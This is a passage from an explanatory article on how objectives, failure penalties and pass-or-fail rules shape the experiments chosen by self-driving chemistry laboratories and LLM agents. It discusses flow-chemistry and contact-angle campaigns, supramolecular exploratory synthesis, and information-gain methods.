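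The score also omits yield, so it measures the inputs to an experiment rather than the inputs needed per gram of product. Experiment 7 got a perfect 100 by using the minimum of every reagent, but its yield was 15.2%, so each mole of product needed 6.6 moles of starting material and 5.9 moles of TFAA. The recipe with the highest yield, 58.8%, scored 74.4. It needed 1.7 moles of starting material per mole of product and at most 6.0 moles of TFAA, based on the largest amount allowed.

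The agent told the operator that its score was not a formal process mass intensity, because the platform does not report the mass of product. But the platform reports yield, and that mass can be calculated from the yield and the amount of starting material. The researchers later calculated reaction mass efficiency, which is the mass of product divided by the mass of reactants.

### Combining greenness with yield

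The green score's indifference to yield matters less once the two are combined. The agent multiplied them:

combined score = 100 × (yield/100)^0.8 × (green score/100)^0.2

This is a weighted geometric mean, which gives zero to any recipe that makes no product. A weighted sum with the same weights would give 20 points to a recipe that made no product but had a perfect green score, the same score it would give a recipe with a 25% yield and a green score of zero.

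When the green score is higher than the yield, an exponent of 0.2 gives it less influence than a weight of 0.2 would in a weighted sum. In the sum, one point of yield is always worth 4 points of green score. In the geometric mean, it is worth 4 times the ratio of green score to yield, or about 7 points for a recipe with a 48.5% yield and a green score of 82.5.

That recipe, from experiment 17, was the campaign's best with the combined objective. After 20 valid results, the operator narrowed the objective to yield alone, and the agent moved all the earlier results into a new campaign. The next experiment gave the 58.8% yield.

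| | Experiment 17 | Experiment 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 48.5% | 58.8% |
| Green score | 82.5 | 74.4 |
| Agent's combined score | 53.9 | 61.6 |
| Weighted sum, yield weight 0.8 | 55.3 | 61.9 |
| Weighted sum, yield weight 0.4 | 68.9 | 68.2 |

Experiment 21 has a yield 10.3 points higher than the other recipe's and a green score 8.1 points lower, so neither recipe dominates. A weighted sum ranks experiment 21 higher once yield's weight exceeds 8.1/(8.1 + 10.3), or about 0.44. With the agent's geometric mean, the break-even weight is about 0.35. Anyone who treats yield as the primary objective would therefore choose experiment 21, and the agent's original objective would also have ranked it first.

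The change of objective may still have helped the software find the recipe, because a search for yield alone does not penalize recipes that use more reagent. But the evidence is a single experiment, and nobody ran the old objective alongside the new one. The combined search might have reached a similar recipe a few experiments later.

Before the campaign began, the operator had seen a plan describing a yield-dominant objective. After 16 results, they asked how the scoring worked and what the software was effectively optimizing. The agent gave the formulas and explained that it was pursuing one weighted compromise, not mapping a Pareto front. People can inspect an objective written this way, but they have to ask, and they need to know enough chemistry to notice what is missing from the answer.

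### The comparison with a human-directed campaign

The researchers compared this campaign with an earlier one that people had set up for the same reaction on the same platform. The earlier campaign also used Bayesian optimization to choose experiments.

| | Agent-directed | Human-directed |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 23 | 50 |
| Highest yield | 58.8% | 70.9% |
| Experiments with zero yield | 2 | 27 |

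The agent's campaign cost 13% less than the other and used 39% as much starting material. The language model alone cost $109.55, more than the chemistry it directed. The researchers attribute the saving mainly to the smaller number of experiments, which is consistent with the agent's campaign costing about 1.9 times as much per experiment. At that rate, it would have lost its cost advantage after about 26 experiments.

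The comparison was not controlled. The two campaigns stopped at different points, and a search that stops early is usually cheaper and finds less. When *La Agente Óptima* compares them at the same spending on consumables, the human-directed campaign leads by 63.9% to 58.8%. The agent's campaign also spent 14 of its 17 guided experiments on the combined objective, so most of it was not aimed at maximizing yield alone.

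There was only one campaign of each kind, so a better method can't be distinguished from a lucky run. The reaction was a published test case for the platform, and the agent's side searched the web before choosing its first recipes. The agent also had human help. When it first set up the NMR analysis, it did not specify a fluorine scan, and the operator noticed that the default was a hydrogen scan, which cannot show the product's fluorine peak.

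The agent's campaign found recipes that used less reagent per unit of product. This would be expected if the green score had kept the search among such recipes, but a single campaign is not enough to show that the score was the cause.

*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a closer comparison on a simpler task, in which one robot mixed food colouring to match three target absorbance spectra. For each target, Bayesian optimization and a language-model agent were given the same objective and 48 experiments each. The agent matched the targets after 10, 23 and 11 experiments. Bayesian optimization needed 21 and 34 for the first two and never matched the third. The prompt did not mention colours, so the agent could not rely on what it knew about mixing them. The comparison still has limits. Bayesian optimization had to start with 12 random mixtures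 while the agent chose its own, and each method had one attempt per target.

In *A Physical Testbed*, as in most such tests, people fixed the objective in advance. The agent in *Agentic-MatriBO* (Zeng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) can replace the surrogate model, the acquisition function or the search strategy during a campaign, but not the objective. On four existing datasets, with five repeats each, it achieved a better average final result than eight other methods. A fixed objective makes this ranking possible. If each agent wrote its own, a high score might mean only that its objective was easy, and comparing the agents would require a separate way to judge their results.

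### Failed measurements entered as 180°

A second physical campaign went wrong because of the numbers its program assigned to failures. The operator asked for a mixture of water, ethanol and the detergent SDS whose droplets meet a surface at an angle of 65° ± 1°. This contact angle is small when a liquid spreads out and large when it beads up. The agent searched the literature and chose two starting mixtures, whose contact angles were 71.4° and 72.7°.

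The program the second agent wrote recorded any failed experiment as 180°, the contact angle of a droplet that does not wet the surface at all. This first happened when the optimizer proposed 60% ethanol, which the platform could not make from its stock solutions. All eight suggestions after that stayed below 20% ethanol, although the best results of the session later came from mixtures with 32 to 50%.

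A calculation shows why one entry had such a large effect. Suppose a surrogate model predicts 71° where it has no data, and uses the kernel from the opening example, in which results one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.61. A single entry of 180° raises the prediction to about 137° one length scale away and about 86° two length scales away. With a target of 65°, the software would avoid both points. If the program had instead entered 73°, close to the worse of the two starting mixtures, the prediction one length scale away would have risen only to about 72°.

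The operator then told the agent about the limit on ethanol, and the agent started a new campaign with the 13 valid results and ethanol capped at 50%. Within two experiments, the search moved to 32% ethanol and reached 68.6°. But two later measurements failed at 30 to 36% ethanol, close to the best results, and the program recorded these as 180° too. The laboratory could make both mixtures, and nothing in the data suggested that they repelled the surface.

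| Campaign | Ethanol range | New experiments | Entered as 180° | Best angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0–60% | 14 | 1 | 70.3° |
| Corrected range | 0–50% | 7 | 2 | 68.6° |
| Failures left out | 0–50% | 5 | 0 | 68.1° |

When the operator asked for a review, the agent identified the 180° entries as the problem. It proposed a third campaign that would keep the 18 valid results, repeat a failed measurement up to twice, and record nothing if it still failed. The operator approved the change. None of the five new experiments failed, so the new rule never applied. With one experiment left, the agent chose 50% ethanol and got 67.8°, the best angle of the session.

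The agent could not determine why the measurements had failed, because the platform reported only that they had. The experimentalist found that the backlight had shifted slightly relative to the droplet, which disrupted the program that traces the droplet's outline. Nobody told the agent this during the campaign. The agent could infer that a missing reading was not a bad result, but it would have needed the camera images to find the fault.

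The agent concluded that 65° was probably out of reach with these ingredients. It recommended repeating the best mixture and, if the result held, changing the ingredients. Repeats were needed because three measurements of one mixture had given 73.6°, 73.4° and 71.4°. This 2.2° spread is wider than the target window and more than half of the session's total improvement of 3.6°. The agent did not use those three measurements in its analysis.

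### What number should a failure get?

The contact-angle campaign had two kinds of failure that needed different treatment, and a third kind is common in other laboratories.

| What went wrong | Example | Suitable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory cannot make the recipe | 60% ethanol | Remove it from the search space |
| The experiment ran but gave no usable product | A film that did not grow | Enter the worst valid result so far |
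| The measurement failed | A shifted backlight | Measure again, or enter nothing |

Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe the second treatment as a way for the surrogate model to learn from failures without anyone inventing a penalty. The self-driving laboratory in *Interpretable self-driving sputter epitaxy* (2026) uses this treatment when searching for films with a low Urbach energy. If a film fails to grow, the software assigns it the highest Urbach energy measured so far.

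Entering nothing also has a drawback, because the model doesn't learn from the attempt and may propose the same recipe again. If the mixture caused the failure, for example by foaming, the laboratory could waste several experiments on it. The agent allowed for this possibility in its last contact-angle experiment by avoiding the high detergent concentrations at which the two measurements had failed.

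The flow-chemistry campaign excluded failures from the start. Its NMR analysis rejected any run in which the product's peak was wider than 0.2 parts per million (ppm), even if it had calculated a yield for that run. Two recipes had to be run more than once.

| Recipe | Attempt | Peak width (ppm) | Yield reading | Entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | First | 0.33 | 25.0% | No |
| 17 | Second | 0.11 | 48.5% | Yes |
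| 19 | First | 0.28 | 27.0% | No |
| 19 | Second | 0.22 | 25.7% | No |
| 19 | Third | 0.11 | 45.1% | Yes |

If the program had accepted every reading, the best recipe of the first phase would have gone into the model at about half its later value. But repeating an experiment until it passes can also bias the results. The limit applies to the shape of the peak, but all three rejected runs also had low yields, so the rule kept the high readings and discarded the low ones. After recipe 19 failed a second time, the agent advised against another attempt because it might pass by chance, but the operator asked for one anyway. More repeats of both recipes would show whether 48.5% and 45.1% are typical.

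### Penalties in the digital campaigns

Óptima also ran five campaigns entirely on computers and treated failures differently from one to the next. In a search for cobalt catalysts, eight of 14 calculations failed, seven because they never settled on a stable geometry and one because it ran out of time. The program gave each failure a penalty of 100 on every objective, although the best successful catalyst scored only 0.192 on the main electronic measure.

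All six successes had the same short linker between the two phosphorus atoms of the ligand. The optimizer used this linker for eight of its ten choices, although it occurs in only a quarter of the library. *La Agente Óptima* calls this the correct response to the data, which is a fair judgment of the optimizer. But the penalties reflected how hard the structures were to calculate, not how well the catalysts would work. The agent recommended improving the starting structures before searching further.

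Another campaign designed porous frameworks that might separate xenon from krypton. The program chose a network type, a node and an edge independently, which allowed 2,800 combinations, but only 420 of them fitted together. Half of the first 30 attempts were impossible to build, and the program scored them as zero. In this case the failures reflected real flaws in the candidates, and the optimizer learned to avoid impossible combinations. The agent then proposed a better solution, a list of 109 combinations that all fitted, and the next 50 attempts all succeeded.

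The new list contained only one of the seven network types, the one used in all 15 first-round successes. The software had dropped the other six types because its early attempts had paired them with the wrong nodes. Those six types accounted for 360 of the 420 valid combinations, and the campaign had not tested any of those 360.

### An inert objective and a biased evaluator

An objective can also fail by having no effect. In a search through 364 phosphine ligands, the operator asked for four objectives, including a penalty for bulk,

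penalty = max(0, volume − 350 cubic ångströms)

Only one of the 48 ligands the campaign evaluated exceeded the limit of 350 cubic ångströms, and it did so by just 2.2. The other 47 all got a penalty of zero, so the volume objective could not distinguish them. That left the atom count, another of the four objectives, as the only one favouring small ligands. The mistake was in the operator's brief, and the agent pointed it out. Estimating volumes takes little computing, so the laboratory could have checked all 364 ligands before the search and chosen a threshold that divided them.

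In another campaign, the objective was right but the calculation of its values was biased. Electrons in an excited molecule can form a singlet or a triplet state, and the singlet normally has the higher energy. The operator wanted the molecule with the smallest singlet-triplet gap from a library that includes molecules with the order reversed, which makes the gap negative. The agent chose a quantum-chemical method that needs little computation but cannot reproduce this reversal. The smallest gap it found was 0.223 electronvolts, while published values for the top molecules are near −0.34.

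On average, the fast method put the gaps 0.33 electronvolts too high. A constant error would not affect a search for the smallest gap, because it would leave the ranking unchanged. The method's ranking agreed fairly well with that of the published values, with a rank correlation of 0.79 across 39 molecules. But if the operator had asked for any molecule with a gap below zero, the campaign would have reported that none existed.

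The agent also wrote objectives for a digital search through the fragments of the 2024 organic laser project: brightness, closeness to a target colour and a penalty for ambiguous structures. One molecule on the resulting Pareto front emitted hardly any light, and the agent flagged it as impractical. A minimum-brightness constraint would have kept it off the front.

### Would chemists have written the same green score?

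The researchers write that the green score's scaling and weights closely match those that operators had designed by hand for earlier, unrelated campaigns on the same family of platforms. They conclude that the agent "independently converged on a comparable and chemically intuitive objective".

The resemblance is encouraging because it suggests that the agent will not surprise chemists with a bizarre definition of greenness. But scaling each variable to its allowed range and weighting every term equally is the obvious choice when nobody has supplied other weights, and two people working separately might well make it too. The word "independently" is also hard to verify, because the researchers cite a June 2026 preprint for the operators' score, and the agent's campaign began in late July with a web search that could have found it.

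Even a perfect match would show only that the agent follows the operators' habits. If the operators had also left out the solvent, the two scores would agree and both would be incomplete.

A better test would be to give the same written request to ten chemists who had not seen the agent's score, and to the agent ten times, and then compare the formulas. If the agent's formulas differed from one another as much as the chemists' did, the score in any one campaign would depend partly on chance.

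They could also test the score against judgments made without it. Chemists could compare the 23 recipes in pairs, with full details of solvents, yields and reagents, and say which recipe in each pair was greener. A life-cycle assessment, which adds up the environmental effects of everything a process uses and discards, could rank the same recipes. Experiments 7 and 21 would be a good first pair, since the green score rates experiment 7 as much greener but experiment 21 uses less reagent per mole of product.

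## Exploratory synthesis without a single score

In most of the campaigns so far, the software needed a number to optimize. In exploratory synthesis, chemists combine reactive ingredients to see what forms, and they often can't say in advance which product they want. *Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry* (Dai, Vijayakrishnan and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses pass-or-fail rules for such reactions. The system comes from the Liverpool group whose robot had earlier maximized hydrogen production.

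### Why these reactions resist a score

Chemists can calculate a yield only after choosing the product. That choice is difficult in supramolecular chemistry, where small building blocks assemble themselves into larger structures. Metal ions and organic molecules that bind to them can form a closed cage, a helicate (strands wound around a row of metal ions), a polymer or a mixture. For one set of ingredients, Dai and colleagues listed 110 chemically reasonable assemblies. If they had maximized the yield of one helicate, a reaction that produced a pure cage would have scored zero.

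Other simple scores also fail. Counting new signals in a spectrum would favour messy mixtures, and rewarding heavy products would favour polymers.

### Two tests for each reaction

A synthesis machine mixed the ingredients and took two samples of each product. Mobile robots carried one sample to a mass spectrometer and the other to a benchtop NMR instrument. The mass spectrometer measures the mass of ions divided by their charge, which shows what atoms a molecule could contain. The NMR spectrum has peaks for the hydrogen atoms in the sample, and the positions of the peaks give evidence about the molecule's structure because they depend on the atoms' surroundings.

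The first set of reactions resembled routine drug chemistry. The chemists combined three amines with two other reagents, which gave six possible products, all ureas or thioureas. The software judged each reaction as follows:

1. Add together the NMR spectra of the starting materials.
2. Calculate the distance between this sum and the spectrum of the reaction mixture. The method, dynamic time warping, locally stretches one curve to line it up with the other, then adds up the remaining differences. A large enough distance is a pass.
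3. Separate the mixture by liquid chromatography and look for the expected product's mass in the main peaks. A match is a pass.
4. Record 1 if the reaction passed both tests and 0 if it did not.
5. Multiply the volumes planned for the next stage by this number, so that the machine dispenses nothing for a failed reaction.

Five of the six reactions passed. The supplementary information to *Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry* gives their NMR distances as 35.8, 36.6, 46.5, 52.2 and 110.3, compared with 23.6 for the reaction that failed. The machine repeated the five at three times the volume, and the results matched the first ones in every case.

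It then tried two further reactions on each product, ten in all. The benchtop NMR spectra were now too crowded to interpret automatically, so the software checked only the products' mass. Seven reactions passed, but one of them had formed the wrong molecule. The expected product had formed an extra ring, which left its mass unchanged. The chemists discovered this only after purifying the product and inspecting its NMR data themselves, and X-ray diffraction confirmed it.

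A separate test of six photocatalysts for one reaction also relied on mass alone. Three of them gave the product.

### A looser rule for unknown assemblies

For the supramolecular reactions, the chemists chose three pyridine compounds, three amines and two metals (zinc and copper), which gave 18 combinations. Because they had no single target, they wrote rules that many different products could satisfy.

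The software calculated 1,110 mass-to-charge values for the 110 possible assemblies, with different numbers of negative ions attached. A list this long produces false matches: if the values were scattered at random over 2,000 units and the software accepted any peak within half a unit, a stray peak would match one of them about 43% of the time. The mass rule therefore required peaks from two different charge states of the same assembly. For example, one zinc cage should appear at 549.26 with a charge of 6+ and at 715.10 with a charge of 5+. Multiplying each value by its charge and subtracting the mass of the attached negative ions gives about 2,735 units in both cases.

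The mixture's NMR spectrum had to have about as many peaks as the spectra of its starting materials combined, but in different positions. This criterion favours a single symmetric product. The zinc cage contains twelve copies of one building block, but all twelve have the same surroundings and so give one set of peaks.

Two of the 18 mixtures passed both tests, one containing the zinc cage and the other a zinc helicate. The machine made each six more times and checked that the spectra matched. It then added six small molecules to see whether either structure would hold them inside. A shift in certain NMR peaks counted as binding. The cage bound three of the molecules and the helicate none, which agrees with earlier findings that helicates have no suitable cavity.

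### What the chemists decided

The software decided which reactions to repeat, scale up or develop, but it tested every combination on the chemists' list, which was a tiny selection of the possibilities. According to the journal's *Peer Review File* on the study, a chemical database contains 2.1 million compounds that include the structure of one of the pyridine building blocks.

The chemists also set the thresholds. In the urea reactions, any NMR threshold between 23.6 and 35.8 would have given the same result. A threshold of 40 would have rejected two of the five successful products and three of the seven reactions that later passed, including the one with the unexpected ring.

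The benchtop NMR instrument was cheap to run and worked with ordinary solvents, but its resolution was low, so the software ignored NMR in two of the tests. Dai and colleagues also chose to give both instruments equal weight, and they note that other chemists could favour one.

The chemists counted a result as interesting if it was a symmetric assembly of a kind they had listed. One referee worried that the exploration "would have been successful no matter the outcome", because it had no benchmark to reach or hypothesis to test. This is a drawback of working without a score, because readers can check whether the software applied its rules correctly but can't tell from the number of passes whether the campaign went well.

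### What a pass-or-fail rule discards

The chemists repeated the supramolecular mixtures by hand and examined them with a better NMR instrument. Of the first six, the software had passed one, and it had rejected two in which known zinc complexes had formed. In one of these two, the benchtop instrument had recorded too many peaks, but the mixture had also failed the mass test, so correcting the peak count alone would not have made it pass. In the other, the complex was mixed with a lot of unreacted starting material.

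A low yield is a poor reason to abandon a discovery, since chemists can often improve the yield. Similarly, with the failed thiourea, the chemists saw traces of the product and thought better conditions might produce more, but the rule recorded only a zero.

Mixture 9 passed the NMR test but failed the mass test. Some structure had formed, but the chemists could not identify it or grow crystals good enough for X-ray diffraction.

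Requiring both tests reduces false alarms but misses more interesting mixtures. Suppose 20 of 1,000 mixtures are interesting, and each test independently passes 80% of the interesting ones and 10% of the rest. The last column assumes that every mixture that passes is repeated six times.

| Rule | Interesting mixtures passed | Other mixtures passed | Repeat reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass both tests | 13 | 10 | 138 |
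| Pass either test | 19 | 186 | 1,230 |

Dai and colleagues had good reason to require both, because repeats use up chemicals and machine time. A laboratory where repeats use little of either and discoveries are rare might prefer the second rule.

### Expected information gain

A laboratory can also choose experiments to reduce its uncertainty about a system, as in the perovskite oxide study in the opening section. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy,

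H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible explanation and the sum covers all of them. Entropy is zero when one explanation is certain, and 1 bit when two are equally likely. The expected information gain of an experiment is

EIG = H(before) − Σ P(y) H(after y)

where P(y) is the probability of outcome y and H(after y) is the entropy that would remain after seeing it.

Suppose the product in a mixture has a 50% chance of being a cage, a 25% chance of being a helicate and a 25% chance of being a polymer. The entropy of this distribution is 1.5 bits. Experiment A shows for certain whether the product is the cage, and experiment B shows for certain whether it is the polymer.

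- If A finds the cage, no uncertainty remains. If it doesn't, the helicate and the polymer are equally likely, which leaves 1 bit. Each outcome has a 50% chance, so the expected gain is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit.
- B has a 25% chance of finding the polymer, which leaves no uncertainty. Otherwise the cage is twice as likely as the helicate, which leaves 0.92 bits. The expected gain is 1.5 − 0.75 × 0.92 = 0.81 bits.

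The laboratory runs A. But if the chemists only want to know whether a polymer will clog their tubing, they can treat the cage and the helicate as one explanation, "no polymer".

| Question | Gain from A (bits) | Gain from B (bits) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of the three products formed? | 1.00 | 0.81 | A |
| Did a polymer form? | 0.31 | 0.81 | B |

The mixture and the experiments are the same in both rows. Only the question has changed, and people chose the question.

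### Brookhaven's scientific value function

Expected information gain requires a model that gives a probability for every outcome. Many visitors to a large X-ray facility arrive with an unfamiliar sample and no such model, and they want to understand the sample rather than maximize a property. In *Flexible formulation of value for experiment interpretation and design*, Carbone, Kim and colleagues (2024) designed a substitute for expected information gain at Brookhaven National Laboratory. After consulting staff and users of the laboratory's X-ray source, they concluded that experts want to see every phase (distinct form of the material) at least once and to measure most densely at the transitions between phases.

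Their scientific value function scores each measurement already made:

U(i) = Σⱼ g(i, j) exp{−½ [h(i, j)/h_min(i)]²}

Here g is the difference between two measurements, such as two diffraction patterns, and h is the difference between the conditions that produced them. The distance from i to its nearest neighbour is h_min. A measurement scores highly if it differs greatly from others made under similar conditions.

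Suppose a material gives one pattern at 0 and 10 °C and another at 20 and 30 °C, and the patterns differ by 1. The values at the four temperatures are 0.15, 0.74, 0.74 and 0.15. Bayesian optimization with a surrogate model of these values would probably measure next between 10 and 20 °C. If a measurement at 15 °C shows the second pattern, the value at 20 °C falls to 0.14 and the highest values are now at 10 and 15 °C, which narrows the search to the interval that contains the change.

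The method reconstructed the phases with roughly a tenth of the error of a regular grid in two simulations, one with four phases along a line and the other with a wavy boundary between two phases.

A harder test used real X-ray data on barium titanate, whose crystal structure changes subtly at three temperatures. The method did no better than conventional ones when g was the plain difference between patterns. Carbone and colleagues then compared the patterns using neural networks trained to recognize the four phases, and the search concentrated on the transitions. But a grid reconstructed the overall composition as well or better, because the measured changes were gradual. The better choice therefore depends on whether researchers care more about the transitions or the whole temperature range.

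### Do these methods escape objective specification?

Carbone and colleagues describe their method as "objective-free", but also as reducing measurements to a scalar objective that software can optimize. The second description is more accurate. Researchers don't have to name a property to maximize, which is useful at a facility with many kinds of sample, but they still have to choose g. The barium titanate example shows how much the results depend on that choice.

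The plain difference between two patterns is a risky default. Doubling a sample's thickness might raise a peak from 100 to 200, which adds 100 to the difference. A faint new peak of height 3 adds only 3, even though it might be the only sign that the atoms are ordered. The plain difference also counts random noise as change, so the software may keep returning to conditions where the instrument is least reliable.

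Information gain has an objective in the same place. Torresi and Friederich explain that an acquisition function is typically the average of a utility, which measures how desirable each possible outcome is. For expected improvement, the utility is the improvement. For information gain, it is the reduction in entropy over only the explanations in the model. Given the mass of the molecule with the extra ring, a model with two explanations, "the expected product formed" and "no reaction", would have assigned almost all the probability to the first. The calculated information gain would have been high even though the conclusion was wrong.

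Novelty has the same difficulty. One referee of the Liverpool study asked, "what is discovery but optimization of novelty in a large parameter space". Dai and colleagues replied that this would require a score for novelty or importance that software could calculate from their mass and NMR data. They had one candidate, the NMR distance from the starting materials. Used as a novelty score, it would have rated the urea at 110.3 three times as novel as the one at 36.6, although the chemists expected both products.

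Even a correct novelty score, free of the disputes that followed A-Lab over which materials were already known, could fail to reflect a result's importance. The zinc cage bound cyclohexanol, which nobody had reported for that cage, but Dai and colleagues did not present this as a discovery because a similar iron cage was already known to bind the same molecule.

### Keeping results nobody asked for

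The main advantage of these methods is that they can keep results no one specified in advance. The supramolecular rule could advance any of 110 assemblies, whereas a search for the highest yield of one would have counted the other 109 as failures. A search for information also runs experiments in regions that a maximizing search would soon abandon, so researchers can use its data to answer more of the questions they think of later.

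Part of this advantage comes from storing complete spectra, which any laboratory can do. The software rejected mixture 9, for example, but its spectra remain available for study.

Someone still has to look at the stored results. Chemists could inspect all 18 supramolecular mixtures, but they could not inspect every spectrum from a campaign that produced many thousands. They could start with the reactions on which the two tests disagree, as they did for mixture 9. In the example with 1,000 mixtures, they would check about 182 to find six interesting ones that the stricter rule had missed. Looking for disagreements would not have caught the molecule with the extra ring, because the software applied only one test at that stage.
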